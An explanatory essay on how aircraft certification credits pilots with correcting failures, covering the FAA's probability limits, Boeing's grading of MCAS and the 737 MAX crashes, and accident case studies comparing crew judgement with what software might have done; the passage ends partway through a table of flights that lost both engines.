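The average probability per flight hour is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, divided by all the hours they fly. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 75,000 hours, or 75 million hours in total, a major condition at its limit would occur about 750 times, and a hazardous one seven or eight times. A catastrophic one would have about a 7 per cent chance of occurring at all.

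The FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. It uses these numbers to supplement engineering judgement. With very few exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

### How pilots lower the grade

When engineers grade the severity of a failure condition, the FAA allows them to count the crew's ability to recognise the failure and act on it as an "alleviating factor". This is called crew credit, and it can reduce a catastrophic grade to a much milder one. For example, if a valve sticks and the cabin loses pressure at cruising altitude, everyone on board is in danger within minutes, but if the crew put on oxygen masks and descend, the passengers will probably experience only about fifteen minutes of discomfort.

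The FAA sets limits on it. The response must not need exceptional skill or strength or get in the way of other safety tasks, and it has to appear in the flight manual. Crew action is also not supposed to take the place of sound design. Before relying on it, the applicant should check that:

1. the aircraft really does provide the indications that the analysis relies on, whatever the cause of the failure and the phase of flight;
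2. the crew will in fact recognise them;
3. the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the required action successfully and in time.

The applicant makes these checks by consulting engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, and may need simulator or flight tests in complex cases. The FAA does not ask for an error rate, because it considers numerical estimates of crew error not currently feasible. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the applicant can treat the corrective action as satisfactorily accomplished, which in a probability calculation means assuming that the crew always takes it.

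The rules treat hidden equipment faults more strictly than a crew's failure to notice a warning. If a backup valve could fail unnoticed, and that failure would matter in combination with another, the applicant should eliminate the hidden fault where practical. Otherwise, one accepted method is to keep the chance that the valve has already failed below 1 in 1,000, so the applicant may have to estimate that chance. The applicant does not have to make a similar estimate of how likely a crew is to miss a warning.

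The definition of a hazardous condition makes relying on pilots especially awkward. A condition can be hazardous because the crew is too overloaded to be relied on to work accurately, yet the applicant should also show that the remaining capabilities of the aircraft and crew are enough to stop it from becoming catastrophic. Both can be true if the few essential tasks are simple, but the safety margin then depends on an overloaded crew.

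### The arithmetic behind crew credit

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. Pilots can correct it, but if they don't, everyone dies. The engineers assume that pilots will correct it and grade it as major, so a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour is acceptable. If crews miss it in a fraction m of cases, the rate of fatal accidents per flight hour is

10⁻⁵ × m

For this to stay within the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, m can be at most 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 10,000. The FAA's method does not include this calculation, and the numbers are only illustrative.

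| Share of failures that crews miss | Fatal accidents per flight hour | Compared with the catastrophic limit | Expected accidents in the 75-million-hour fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ | At the limit | 0.075 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times over | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 times over | 7.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times over | 75 |

A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would be almost impossible to confirm in a simulator. If n crews face the failure independently and each has a probability m of missing it, the chance that all of them respond correctly is (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that m is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 crews in a row without a miss. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) write that the agency's tests to set training requirements for a new aircraft usually involve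 only two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. If three out of three crews respond correctly, the miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the same level of confidence.

### Grading without the pilot

With no pilot or other means of correcting it, the failure in this example becomes catastrophic. Its acceptable probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, a factor of 10,000. The ban on single failures also applies, so designers can't solve the problem just by fitting a more reliable part.

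They could fit two independent parts instead. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit. But if a failed part can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the chance that one has already failed is up to 1 in 100, and the combined rate rises to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. So the aircraft also needs a monitor that finds the first fault quickly.

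Another option is to have software do what the pilot would have done. By the same arithmetic, it must miss the failure or respond wrongly no more than once in 10,000 times. Engineers can estimate how often the computer's hardware will fail, but the likelihood of a design mistake is harder to estimate. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process is more rigorous where an error would do more harm, but it doesn't produce an error rate either.

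Replacing the pilot with software therefore replaces one unknown error rate with another. Software is easier to test, because a program can easily be run through 30,000 simulated failures, while testing 30,000 crews is not feasible. However, those runs only provide evidence about failures that somebody thought to simulate.

Reducing the crew can also change grades that don't depend on missed corrections. A failure that gives two pilots significantly more work might overload one pilot flying alone. Its grade would then go from major to hazardous, with a limit 100 times stricter, even though the equipment and the failure were the same.

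### How Boeing graded MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The fullest account of crew credit in Boeing's assessment of MCAS is the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report that relies on preliminary accident reports to describe the accident flights.

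As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

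The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. If that sensor was stuck at a high value, the measured angle never fell below the threshold. A pilot who corrected the trim had about five seconds before MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
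- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots follow the memory procedures they have trained for.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, not just the MAX. They were consistent with the regulations and with the FAA's flight-test guide, which also assumed that pilots would retrim immediately.

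On this basis, Boeing graded unintended MCAS operation in the normal flight envelope as major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the movements continued, pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow its procedure, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trimming by hand.

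The grade affected the design because the rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not respond in time to prevent a crash, the rules would not have allowed one faulty sensor to set off the sequence.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. The engineers did not simulate a cause for the movement, because they wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to it regardless of the cause.

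In flight, however, a false angle-of-attack reading also activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The NTSB found none of these effects in the simulator tests or in the safety assessment it reviewed. Boeing had tested whether pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer on its own, which is much easier than recognising it amid several simultaneous warnings.

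Boeing had one more chance to catch this after it decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the grade unchanged.

### What three crews did

On the first of the three flights that the NTSB describes, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered this and several later movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. The captain set them to cutout again, and the crew flew on to their destination using manual trim. They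 worked through three checklists during the flight.

Moving the switches back was the kind of test described earlier, in which a pilot acts to get another reading. It showed that the electric trim was involved, but the crew still did not know why.

The same aircraft took off with a different crew on 29 October 2018 as Lion Air flight 610. The faulty left sensor still read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, which was a sensible way to check instruments that disagreed. The crew countered the first two MCAS movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, though the crew may not have known this. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered each movement, but the last few only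 partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway stabilizer procedure for the MAX. The procedure described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain only partly countered this. He fully countered the next movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required.

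But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, the nose went down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

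The accident crews did some of what Boeing had assumed they would. They noticed the nose-down forces and retrimmed, in one case more than 20 times. But retrimming did not end the problem, because MCAS started again after five seconds. The runaway stabilizer procedure would have ended it, but neither crew carried it out at the first nose-down movement. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response.

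Three flights are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the rate that the arithmetic requires. If crews lost the aircraft in only 1 in 10,000 such failures, the chance of losing at least two aircraft in three would be about 3 in 100 million. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, it would be about 1 in 3,400. Both figures depend on the flights being independent and on no other crews having met the same failure and dealt with it, but a few unrecorded successes would not bring the rate anywhere near 1 in 10,000.

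### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then other manufacturers of transport aircraft, to revisit assessments that had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert the crew might face. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for the FAA to write those methods into its rules. Finally, it called for systems that help crews identify which action to take first when several alerts occur at once.

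The FAA approved a modified 737 MAX in November 2020. The new version of MCAS compares the two sensors and does not operate if they disagree by too much, so a single false reading no longer activates it. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to Cardosi and colleagues, the Act requires the FAA to ensure that applicants have made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. In a presentation on its work under the Act, the FAA (2021) committed to addressing all the recommendations from expert reviews of the MAX.

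The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the rule itself in August 2024. The new 25.1309 treats hazardous conditions as a separate class, as manufacturers already did, and explicitly states that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. It is also stricter about hidden faults. It requires the aircraft to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner", a phrase the FAA added after Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators asked for it. The rule covers new aircraft types and significant changes to older ones.

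Most of this work began long before the MAX accidents, and the FAA lists four older NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses but none of the seven from 2019. The FAA also made one requirement about crews less binding by moving it from the regulation to the advisory circular, whose methods are voluntary. That requirement had applicants analyse the warnings a crew would get, the action required and the crew's ability to detect faults. The regulation still requires designs that minimise crew error.

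The circular goes further than the rule in dealing with what happened on the MAX. The FAA now asks applicants to consider what happens if the crew does nothing or responds late, as well as the response time, the complexity of the action and the number of failure conditions the crew faces. An assessment that followed this advice should have exposed the danger of MCAS, because a late response led to a crash. But the circular still sets no standard response time and no limit on how often a crew may fail.

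### How many seconds to allow

A standard response time would be hard to set. The most direct figures that Cardosi and colleagues found come from simulator studies of one aircraft in the early 1980s. Pilots took two or three seconds to detect an alert that needed immediate action, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to begin acting. The researchers therefore suggested allowing 8 to 11 seconds.

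The figures are very different in other situations. In a simulator study of collision-avoidance alerts, pilots moved the controls within one to seven seconds. In a later study, where a preliminary alert had warned them 40 seconds earlier, they averaged less than two seconds. When the NTSB studied whether the Airbus A320 that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 could have reached an airport, it allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the bird strike, work out how much thrust they had lost and choose a course of action.

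A single number for the delay would therefore be too long for some failures and far too short for others, and surprise can make the delay longer. Cardosi and colleagues add that simulator results should be treated as the best case, and suggest collecting anonymized data on pilots' performance in service.

The FAA's main guidance on designing cockpits around human error is still *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which the agency listed as active in late 2025. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, has tried to fill some of the gaps. In its review of the MAX recommendations, GAMA (2023) treated assumptions about crews, response time and the choice of test pilots as separate topics. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), which it submitted to the FAA and three foreign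 regulators that December, includes a method, also voluntary, for choosing pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft. Regulators already expected representative pilots, but GAMA found no detailed guidance on how to select them.

### Whether to put a number on pilots

Cardosi and colleagues think the FAA is right not to assign error rates to crews. Identical components should behave the same way under the same conditions, but pilots differ in training, experience and fatigue, and the same pilot may respond differently to the same failure on another day. They cite interviews in which none of the manufacturers found human error probabilities useful in safety assessments. A figure such as 1 in 10,000, taken from a handful of simulator sessions, would be nearly meaningless despite looking precise.

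The safety record also suggests that crew credit works better than the simple multiplication implies. Suppose every airliner had 100 failure conditions like the invented one, each occurring as often as the major grade allows, and crews missed one in 100. A world fleet flying 50 million hours a year would then have 500 fatal accidents a year from these failures alone. The actual number is far lower, so the failures must be rarer than the limit, fewer of them must be deadly when missed, or crews must miss fewer than one in 100. Accident totals can't show which, but they make it implausible that the whole system is as fragile as the worst rows of the table.

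Giving pilots no credit at all would also create risks. Every correction a crew now makes would need an automatic backup, and each backup could fail or operate when it shouldn't. MCAS itself was an automatic function that Boeing added to improve handling.

Still, being unable to estimate an error rate is a poor reason to treat it as zero. In 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods for testing pilots' responses probably already existed. About four years later, Cardosi and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no valid way to reliably predict what pilots will do in service. Sherry and Bashatah (2025) argue in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* that the standards have to change because the job of operators of automated systems is increasingly to step in when something goes wrong.

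When applicants can't validate an assumption their analysis depends on, the FAA tells them in its circular to build in extra conservatism or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. For crews, this would mean working out how many missed responses a design can tolerate, instead of estimating how many there will be. If a potentially fatal failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the design can tolerate one miss in 10,000, and nobody can demonstrate that crews miss so rarely. If the failure is a thousand times rarer, the design can tolerate one miss in 10, and a test in which 29 representative crews all respond correctly would support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. The test would have to include all the alerts that the real failure produces, and crews who know they are in a simulator may do better than crews on an ordinary flight.

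## What accident investigations show about crews' judgement

Accident investigators study crews who, unlike crews in a simulator, had no reason to expect trouble when they took off. Flight recorders often let investigators follow the pilots' actions second by second. But investigators only study flights that went wrong, and they usually know how a flight ended before they judge the crew's decisions.

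### How one study chose fourteen rescues

Sarter and colleagues looked for accidents to commercial transport aircraft that ended better than anyone might have expected because of something the pilots did. They found candidates mainly in the FAA's database of lessons learned and among the airmanship awards of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. They chose 14, from 1988 to 2018.

For each accident, the researchers went through investigation reports, journal articles, interviews and television documentaries, and listed what the crew did beyond routine flying and following checklists. They divided these actions into adaptations of existing rules and new solutions, which are knowledge-based in Rasmussen's sense. Two researchers coded the actions and checked each other's work. For example, the captain of the Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage in 1988 chose a low flap setting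 for landing because the aircraft became harder to control with more flap. The researchers classed this as an adaptation. They classed the pilots' use of hand signals when noise made speech impossible as a new solution.

The researchers left out the crews' errors because they were studying positive contributions. The same 737 crew descended at 280 to 290 knots with the speedbrakes out, despite a checklist instruction to limit their speed if they doubted that the aircraft was structurally sound. American Airlines 1400, another of the 14, had an engine fire after leaving St Louis in 2007. The researchers credit its crew with abandoning a landing when the nose wheel had not come down, and with choosing a longer runway. The NTSB found that the crew had also prolonged the fire by interrupting an emergency checklist to do nonessential tasks.

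A collection assembled this way can show that crews have escaped certain kinds of trouble, and how, but not how often crews succeed. If 1,000 crews met emergencies like these, a researcher looking for 14 rescues would find them whether 900 crews saved their aircraft or only 100 did, and the 14 might look much the same in either case.

Sarter and colleagues grouped the accidents by type of failure and described four kinds of case in which they expect people to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. The first is a hidden structural defect, such as a badly made oil pipe that breaks after many flights, when somebody has to work out how badly the aircraft is damaged. The second is a hidden software fault, which can make an aircraft behave in ways its crew has never seen. The third is a failure for which the crew has no procedure, and the fourth is a flood of alerts that gives the crew too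 many procedures to follow. The accidents are good evidence that pilots can solve such problems, but weaker evidence that only pilots can, because none of the 14 aircraft had an automatic system designed to take over the pilots' judgement.

### United 232: steering with the throttles

The study's main example of an unlisted failure is United 232, a DC-10 that lost all three hydraulic systems. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all thought this so unlikely that nobody wrote a procedure for it.

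On 19 July 1989, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when the engine in its tail broke up. The crew heard an explosion and at first took it for a loss of cabin pressure. The engine instruments showed that the tail engine had failed, so they tried to shut it down. Its throttle and fuel lever had jammed, so they cut off its fuel with the firewall valve.

The first officer was holding full left aileron and full nose-up elevator, but the aircraft was descending in a right turn. The controls no longer worked, and the crew's attempt to restore hydraulic power with a backup generator failed. The captain pulled back the left throttle. With more thrust on the right, the nose swung left and the wings came level.

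The crew asked the airline's maintenance engineers for ideas, but the engineers had none. So the pilots experimented to learn what they could do with the two remaining engines. They could turn the aircraft right but not left, so they flew to Sioux City in a series of right-hand circles. The aircraft also kept rising and sinking in a slow cycle called a phugoid, losing speed as it climbed and gaining speed as it descended. To damp the cycle, the pilots added power when the nose dropped and reduced power when it rose.

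The crossover arithmetic helps to explain why this worked as well as it did. A textbook approximation for the period of a phugoid is

T = π√2 · V / g

where V is the aircraft's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 215 knots, the average speed just before touchdown, T is about 50 seconds. A person can correct an oscillation that slow even if the engines take several seconds to respond. Close to the ground, the crew needed a much faster loop and did not have one. At about 100 feet, the right wing dropped and the nose pitched down. The aircraft was sinking at 1,620 feet a minute, so it was less than four seconds from the runway. The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board.

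Denny Fitch, a DC-10 check airman (a pilot who examines other pilots) who happened to be travelling as a passenger, worked the throttles. He knew about the 1985 crash of a Japan Air Lines aircraft that had also lost its hydraulics, had wondered whether a pilot could control an aircraft with the throttles alone, and had practised it in a simulator. The captain, Alfred Haynes, later put luck first among the reasons so many people survived. The weather was clear and the land was flat. The emergency services were changing shifts, which doubled the available staff, and 285 members of the National Guard were on duty nearby.

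Sarter and colleagues found that an additional pilot helped the crew in half of the 14 accidents. The rescues are therefore weaker evidence about an ordinary two-pilot crew, and weaker still about a pilot flying alone. United 232 shows that thrust can partly replace the flight controls, and that people worked this out within minutes. It doesn't show how well a program could have steered with thrust, because the DC-10 didn't have one. Engineers could have written one if they had taken the failure seriously, as Fitch did.

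### Qantas 32: when to ignore a procedure

Four minutes after leaving Singapore on 4 November 2010, the crew of an Airbus A380 heard two bangs. The second of its four engines had broken up, and debris had punctured the left wing and damaged the fuel system, flaps and one of the hydraulic systems. The cockpit display that lists faults and how to respond to them began to fill with messages. Sarter and colleagues put the number at nearly 60 in one chapter and 137 in another.

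The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew entered a holding pattern to work through the messages, which took about 50 minutes. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two who were there to check the others. The captain flew while the rest dealt with the display, and one of them went into the cabin to look at the wing.

Several messages reported that the left wing was becoming lighter than the right. The procedure was to open valves and move fuel from the heavier wing to the lighter one. But the pilot who went to look had seen through a window that fuel was leaking from the left wing, so the crew concluded that the transfer would feed the leak and left the fuel where it was. The display could not show the leak, and the imbalance alone could also have meant that the engines had burned fuel unevenly.

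Nine years earlier, the crew in another of the study's rescues had made the opposite choice. Air Transat 236, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night when a fuel line to its right engine cracked. The first sign was an odd combination of oil temperature and pressure, which neither the crew nor the airline's engineers could explain. Half an hour later, a warning showed that the right wing was short of fuel. The crew made the problem worse by pumping fuel across from the left, because that fuel leaked away too. Nine minutes after they began, they realised that more than 14,000 pounds of fuel were missing and turned towards the Azores. Both engines stopped before they got there. In a remarkable piece of flying, the pilots glided the last 75 miles and landed with everyone alive.

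Software could have found the Air Transat leak by continuously subtracting the fuel burned from the fuel on board at departure and comparing the result with what was left in the tanks. A growing difference suggests a leak. But after damage like that on Qantas 32, the fuel readings may also be wrong, in which case someone still needs to look at the wing.

Before landing, the Qantas crew used a computer tool to check whether the runway was long enough. The aircraft was 50 tons over its maximum landing weight, with damaged brakes and flaps, and the tool could not produce an answer. The pilots had entered a wet runway as a precaution, but they knew it was dry. When they changed the entry, the tool calculated that the aircraft would stop with about 100 metres to spare. It stopped 150 metres from the end, still leaking fuel. Firefighters covered the fuel with foam, and the crew had the passengers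 leave by stairs instead of emergency slides, which often cause injuries. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

A flood of alerts is partly a human problem, since a program could process 60 messages at once without being overloaded. But the program would still have to detect that a procedure no longer suited the aircraft. The A380's warning system, itself a fixed program, kept prompting the crew to carry out the fuel transfer.

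### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising in smooth air off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing nearly everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The nose dropped again less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the pitch-downs to the way the flight-control computers compared sensor readings.

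An A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its flight-control computers read all three values 25 times a second. An easy way to combine three readings is to take the median, or middle value, because a single bad reading then has little effect. The computers did this for most measurements but not for angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

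1. In normal operation, they limited how quickly the value they used could change.
2. If the reading from sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, they stopped using current readings and used the last good value from memory for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected the air data from that source for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they used the current average once, without limiting its rate of change or comparing it with the median.

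This handled two sorts of fault well. If a bad reading lasted, the computers rejected it after one second, before the memory period ended, and used sensor 3 instead. If it was brief, it was gone by the time they checked again. The designers had not considered a reading that went bad, recovered, and went bad again just as the memory period ended.

On Qantas 72, the unit that processed the data from sensor 1 was sending out false values in short bursts, or spikes. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with values like these:

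| Time from the start of the first spike | Value from sensor 1 | Value from sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Far too high | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Spike over, before 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds, with a new spike under way | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |

The last value is the average of 50.6 and 2.3. The aircraft would have been stalling at a real angle of attack of 26 degrees, so two automatic protections pushed the nose down. One moved the elevators by 4 degrees and the other by 6. If sensor 3 also read about 2.3 degrees, the median would have been 2.3 and the aircraft would have flown on normally.

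Peer reviews, a safety assessment and extensive testing had all missed this flaw in the early 1990s. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft, a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, and the certification limit for hazardous effects is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the system met the standard even with this flaw.

About two minutes before the nose first dropped, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots heard alerts for both a stall and an overspeed, though they could not have known what these warnings meant. The captain noticed that the speed and altitude were fluctuating on one display but steady on the first officer's display and the standby instruments, and used the steady readings. When the nose dropped, the captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. In the second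 pitch-down, it had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. Each time, the captain then recovered the lost height, 690 feet in the first pitch-down and 400 feet in the second.

The crew never found the cause. They decided that the fault messages were not helping, and switching off one of the computers, as the airline's maintenance staff suggested, did not stop the warnings. With people hurt and a third pitch-down possible, they flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport, Learmonth, and descended carefully in wide circles. Even without a diagnosis, they could see that they should land soon and avoid flying near the aircraft's limits.

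It is less clear that the crew saved the aircraft from the software flaw. The ATSB called their response timely and appropriate, but thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse. Each command to pitch down lasted only a few seconds, and close to the ground the protections could not respond to such spikes. In simulated flights just above 500 feet, where only one of the protections would have been active, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

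The investigation also casts doubt on how Sarter and colleagues coded the flight. They credit the captain with a knowledge-based decision to fly by hand instead of engaging the second autopilot. According to the ATSB, the crew did engage it for 15 seconds, and the captain disconnected it because the unreliable-airspeed procedure required it. By the study's own definitions, he was following a rule. This is only one action among dozens, but it shows that researchers can easily mistake ordinary procedure for insight when the outcome is good.

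Airbus had recognised that if two sensors went wrong together, the computers could reject the correct one, but considered this extremely improbable. In 2012, ice on the angle-of-attack sensors of an EVA Air A330 caused another pitch-down. The pilot recovered by switching off the units that supplied the air data, which pilots had not trained to do. This incident is a better example than Qantas 72 of a crew saving an aircraft from its own flight-control system.

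### US Airways 1549: the river or the runway

The study's 14 rescues do not include the best-known one of recent decades. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew ditched in the Hudson River about 8.5 miles from the airport, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), and all 155 people on board survived.

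The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, gave up the alternatives one at a time. The FAA's accident summary, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, describes how he first told air traffic control that the aircraft was turning back. The controller offered runway 13 at LaGuardia, and Sullenberger replied that they might end up in the river. The controller then offered two more runways there. Sullenberger turned down the first, doubted that they could reach any runway, and asked about an airport to their right, Teterboro, which they did not reach. Meanwhile, the crew completed nine of the 15 steps in the first part of a three-part checklist before they ran out of time.

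Pilots later flew Flight 1549's situation in simulators. They could reach LaGuardia if they turned back as soon as the birds hit, but only just, and HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* notes that this left little or no time to assess the situation. An aircraft gliding at 200 knots covers nearly two nautical miles in the 35 seconds that the NTSB allowed for a real crew to react, so a return that barely worked with an immediate turn left no room for that delay. Airbus told the NTSB that a return to runway 13 was technically feasible but still agreed with the decision to ditch, as MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported. The NTSB also concluded that the river was a better choice than trying for an airport, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

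Sullenberger explained the decision not to turn back to the NTSB with the words "I cannot afford to be wrong", which ABC7 New York reported. The reasoning is easy to write down. Let p be the probability of reaching the runway and q the share of people who would survive a ditching. If falling short of the runway would kill everyone, turning back saves more lives on average only if

p > q

If Sullenberger expected 80 per cent of the people on board to survive a landing in the river (an invented figure), a 70 per cent chance of reaching LaGuardia was too low. The chance needed was higher still because an aircraft that came down in the city could also kill people on the ground.

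A program could have calculated the gliding distance in a fraction of a second, perhaps soon enough for the plane to reach LaGuardia. But it would also have had to estimate whether the engines would recover. In 2010, the NTSB wrote that no engine on the market could show pilots what kind of damage it had suffered, only that it had a problem. A program that turned back at once would have risked everyone's lives on a very small margin, so whether it would have done better than the crew depends on how its designers had programmed it to weigh that risk.

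The outcome also depended on equipment. The aircraft's front slides doubled as rafts, and 64 people used them. The NTSB (2010) said in a press release that without these, many of those people would probably have ended up in the water.

### Two crews that misread their aircraft

In 2009, the autopilot of Air France 447, an Airbus A330, disconnected over the Atlantic because the airspeed readings became unreliable. The pilot made large, rapid inputs in roll and raised the nose by up to 11 degrees within 10 seconds. The aircraft stalled, and the crew neither recognised the stall nor recovered from it. Sarter and colleagues think startle may explain the pilot's first inputs.

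Unreliable airspeed was a listed failure, and the captain of Qantas 72 had followed a procedure for it on the same type of aircraft the year before. Another crew in the study, on ExpressJet 4291 in 2015, lost both of their air data computers at night among thunderstorms. They switched off the autopilot, set the engine power according to the checklist, asked air traffic control to read out their altitude and groundspeed, and landed safely in San Antonio.

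The crews of ExpressJet 4291, Qantas 72 and Air France 447 all received airspeed information they could not fully trust. The first two crews checked it against something else before relying on it. But disbelieving an instrument is not always right. The Qantas crew had good reason to think their stall warnings were false, because other instruments showed normal flight. Air France 447 was actually stalling, and a crew who had learned to distrust stall warnings could have made the same mistake as its crew.

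The crew of TransAsia 235 faced an even more familiar kind of emergency. On 4 February 2015, 37 seconds after the ATR 72 took off from Taipei, a fault in an automatic system feathered the right engine's propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air so that they produced no thrust. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but the crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the left engine, which was working normally. The aircraft climbed no higher than about 1,500 feet and crashed into a river, killing 43 of the 58 people on board.

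Shutting down an engine is hard to undo at that height, so it was worth taking a few seconds to check that they had the right one. Sarter and colleagues note that the crew acted without cross-checking. An observer was in the cockpit with the two pilots, so an extra person does not always prevent such a mistake. A program would probably have done better than the crew in this accident. If its engine readings were correct, it could have compared the two engines and refused to shut down the only one producing thrust. However, an automatic system had also feathered the other propeller.

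### Five flights without engines

Sarter and colleagues compared TransAsia 235 with four other flights that lost the thrust of both engines:

| Flight | Why it lost both engines | Altitude when this happened | Pilots | Airport in range | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 (Boeing 737) | Heavy rain and hail | 16,500 feet | 3 | No | 0 of 45 |
| Air Transat 236 (Airbus A330) | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 2 | Yes | 0 of 306 |
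| SAS 751 (MD-81) | Ice from the wings | About 3,000 feet | 3 | No | 0 of 129 |
| Tuninter 1153 (ATR 72) | No fuel left, because of a wrong fuel gauge | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 2 | Yes | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 (ATR 72) | Fault in one, crew shut down the other | About 1,500 feet | 2 and an observer | No | 43 of 58 |

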